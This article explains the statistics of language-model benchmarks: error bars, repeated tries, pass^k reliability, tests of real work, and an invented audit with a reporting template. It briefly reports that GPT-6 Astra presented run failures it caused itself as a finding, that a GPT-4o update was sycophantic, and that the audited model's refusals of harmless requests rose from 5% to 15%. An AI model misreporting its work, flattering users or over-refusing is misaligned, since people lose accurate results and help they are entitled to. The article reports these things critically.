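MGSM uses the same 250 problems in each language, so its 2,500 questions provide only about as much statistical information as 700 independent ones. Miller thinks the confidence intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading tests are probably too narrow because the questions in those tests aren't independent either.

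When items come in groups of m, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the differences dᵢ within a group. If the 500 questions above consisted of five on each of 100 passages and ρ were 0.25, the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.8. The interval would run from −1.5 to 9.5, and the gain would no longer be significant.

### Repeated tries and repeated training

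A model's answer to one question can vary from try to try. With K tries per question, the squared standard error of a score is

SE² = (variance between questions + variance between tries / K) / n

so extra tries shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two tries cut the total variance by a third and four tries cut it by half. No number of tries can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a test of 198 questions, ten tries from each model instead of one would lower the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

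The tester should average the tries for each question before calculating the standard error. Counting ten tries at 198 questions as 1,980 independent items would make the result look far more precise than it is.

Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the temperature to zero, even though this takes less compute than extra tries. In his true-or-false example, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, which triples the variance between questions. The total variance is then as large as it was with one ordinary try per question, and extra tries can no longer reduce it.

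All of this concerns two finished models, which is enough for a claim about a particular release. But a claim about a training method ("this dataset improves instruction following") also has to allow for luck in training. The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, can make one run better than another. Suppose three runs of the same recipe gain 4, 1 and 6 points. The average is 3.7 and the standard error is 1.5. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −2.6 to 9.9. Repeating a large training run is expensive, but a developer who has done only one should say so.

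Readers also need to know what a published error bar represents. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist that requires researchers to name the source of variation and say whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error, so an unexplained "±2" is hard to interpret.

### Several benchmarks at once

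If tuning has no effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a significant result on each benchmark. Across ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest protection is to name one primary benchmark in advance, as recommended in "Choosing benchmarks that match the claim", and to correct the results on the others for multiple comparisons.

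Holm's method is a standard correction for testing several benchmarks at once. It uses p-values, which give the chance of a result at least this extreme if tuning did nothing. With ten benchmarks, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose five of the ten p-values are below 0.05: 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.03 and 0.045. The first two pass. The third fails because 0.008 is more than 0.05/8, and all the later ones fail too. The 4-point gain on 500 questions has a p-value of about 0.045, so it would count as evidence on a primary benchmark but not as one of these ten results.

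Holm's method limits the chance of reporting even one false gain, which is stricter than necessary for some purposes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false gains among those reported, and the first three gains would pass under it. Either method is reasonable if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

### What a model can do and what it does reliably

An average over tries can hide a difference that matters a great deal to users. Pass@k requires only one success in k tries, while its counterpart pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Take two invented models with the same average score:

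| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B has a 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Model B is better for someone who can check the answers and try again, while Model A is better for a process that runs unattended, if its operator knows which questions to keep away from it. To estimate pass^k from n tries with c correct, the tester calculates C(c, k) / C(n, k). If five of six tries succeed, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

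Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. Some of the results, in percent:

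| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed.

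Some of that widening is arithmetic, since small error rates compound over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all the questions, it would answer all 16 questions in a family correctly only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual rate is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, which is what most people would call unreliability.

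The questions are also unrepresentative, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, and twelve of the models had higher single-try scores on a slightly different set of questions. Nobody asked the raters each question four times.

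A model's reliability can improve while the best it can do stays the same. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strictest score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of at least one success in a family stayed close to 100%. Instruction tuning that makes a model use an existing ability more consistently could produce the same pattern. A tester who reported only pass@k would then miss an improvement that users would notice immediately.

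Developers tend to publish how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts, which is more flattering than how often it succeeds every time. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If the attempts are independent, these figures imply that the model would solve only about 60% to 74% of the tasks on all four attempts.

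### Comparing scores with useful work

A model that reliably answers short questions may still not be able to do useful work. Epoch AI tests this by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, in areas such as graphic design and data-centre research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help.

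Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that each met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is the same error as counting unreadable answers as wrong (see "Giving the base and the tuned model a comparable test").

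The November round covered newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six models met the employee standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that the two are tied on Epoch's index and three points apart on Artificial Analysis's. A top score on such an index therefore doesn't mean that a model can do this work unaided.

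Small differences between models on such a test are weak evidence that one is better. The October test had 11 tasks. If the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across those tasks (an invented but plausible figure), the margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points either way. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing solved tasks lowers later averages, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

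A model that leads a test of professional work overall may still be weak in one field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An index can also hide such differences. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Epoch's index by field and finds that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. "Real work", like "helpfulness", is not a single property, so the choice of tasks matters as much as in any other benchmark.

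Epoch's graders judge the finished work, not whether the model helped anyone. To measure that, a tester would need to randomly give people one of two assistants without telling them which, and have someone else check whether they completed their tasks correctly. Asking users what they thought is a poor substitute, because the sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well when OpenAI tried it on a small group of users. Randomized trials have to be large, however. If 60% of people succeed with one assistant and 64% with the other, and each person does one task, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person use both assistants, in random order and on different tasks, would reduce that number for the same reason that pairing items does.

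### An invented audit

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. Error bars cover only the noise. If the base model had a bad prompt or the tuned model had seen the questions, adding more items gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. An audit therefore has to deal with the sources of bias and recalculate the interval at each step.

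Suppose a developer announces that tuning has made a model "more helpful and safer", and cites a 12-point gain on a benchmark of 1,000 math word problems. An auditor gets the model's weights from before and after tuning, and the result for every item.

| Step | What the auditor changes | Base | Tuned | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | Nothing: one chat prompt for both models and a strict script | 52% | 64% | 12 | 8.9 to 15.1 |
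| Giving the base and the tuned model a comparable test | Each model gets its best prompt, and the grader accepts a correct answer in any format | 60% | 65% | 5 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| Separating ability from practice on the test's question type | Both models first train on the same practice problems | 66% | 69% | 3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Checking whether test questions leaked into training | Only the 800 items with no match in the training data count | 65% | 67% | 2 | −1.1 to 5.1 |

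In the last row, 88 items were answered correctly only by the tuned model and 72 only by the base model. The interval includes zero, so the auditor can't rule out that tuning added no mathematical ability. The data also fit a gain of 4 or 5 points, but not one of 12. The auditor would need about 3,900 unleaked items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

The effect of the leak is uncertain. The gain is 7 points on the 200 leaked items and 2 points on the rest, but the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 7 points. The auditor should still prefer the result for the unleaked items, for the reason given in the section on leaks.

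The remaining checks deal with the rest of the announcement:

- "Choosing benchmarks that match the claim": word problems can't show that a model is more helpful in general, so the auditor narrows the claim to school mathematics.
- "Checking whether an AI judge rewards style": the developer also reported a 58% win rate, which falls to 51% on pairs of similar length.
- "Reading a public leaderboard based on human votes": the advertised rank belongs to the best of eight private variants, so the auditor sets it aside until the model has a rating from new votes.
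- "Measuring safety separately from capability": refusals of harmful requests rose from 80% to 90%, but refusals of harmless lookalikes rose from 5% to 15%. The d′ score fell from 2.5 to 2.3, so the model refuses more without being any better at recognising harm.

The table's split of 7 points for format, 2 for practice and 1 for leakage depends on the order of the checks, because practice also teaches a base model how to lay out its answers. If the auditor had started with equal practice and kept the strict script, the gain might have fallen from 12 points to 4, and fair grading would then have removed only 1 more. The split would have been 8 points for practice and 1 for format, with the same 3 points left. Averaging the two orders gives 4 points for format and 5 for practice. This is a fair way to divide the total if someone needs a division, though it takes extra test runs. The gain that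 remains after all the checks doesn't depend on their order.

The original 12-point gain was still real for a user who sends both models the same chat prompt and reads the answers with the same script. The developer's mistake was to present it as evidence that the tuned model was better at mathematics.

### A one-page reporting template

An audit like this is possible only if the developer publishes the details of the test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four companies published with their new models within about a week in September 2026. The tables mixed the companies' own results with numbers taken from leaderboards and competitors. On AutomationBench, a test for agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's.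 A table that took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol ahead by almost 20 points.

Marie thinks it is fine to reuse a published score if the source is clear and the protocol is the same. For agents, the protocol includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and controls retries. He cites SWE-agent, a harness whose developers improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by 10.7 points without changing the model.

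The template below covers these details, and its last column shows the entries for the invented audit. If the developer has no result for a row, that should be noted in the entry.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence naming the property and the users | Better at school mathematics (announced as "more helpful") |
| Models | Exact versions, and the number of training runs | Base and tuned release, one run |
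| Benchmark | Version, items, groups of related items, and whether it is the primary one | 1,000 unrelated problems, primary |
| Protocol | Prompts, worked examples, temperature, reasoning effort, tries, output limit, harness and grader | Best of four prompts for each model, one try, no tools, lenient grader |
| Borrowed scores | Source and protocol of every score the developer did not measure | None |
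| Gain as published | Both scores, the difference and its interval | 12 points (8.9 to 15.1) |
| Gain in a comparable test | The same, with the share of unreadable answers | 5 points (2.2 to 7.8) |
| Gain after equal practice | The same, with the practice data | 3 points (0.2 to 5.8) |
| Gain on unmatched items | The same, with the matching rule | 2 points (−1.1 to 5.1) on 800 items |
| Judges and votes | Judge version, agreement with people, result at matched length, and number of variants tested | 58% win rate, 51% at matched length; eight variants |
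| Safety | Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes, with the change in capability | 80% to 90%, and 5% to 15% |
| Reliability | Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k with the same k for both models | No data beyond one try |
| Error bars | Method, source of variation, and any correction for several benchmarks | Paired, variation between items only, no correction for a single primary benchmark |
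| Not tested | Checks that the developer skipped or could not do | Other training runs, paraphrased leaks, real users |
| Supported claim | What remains, with its benchmark and protocol | With the published prompt and script, the tuned model scores 12 points higher. The evidence that it is better at mathematics is weak. |
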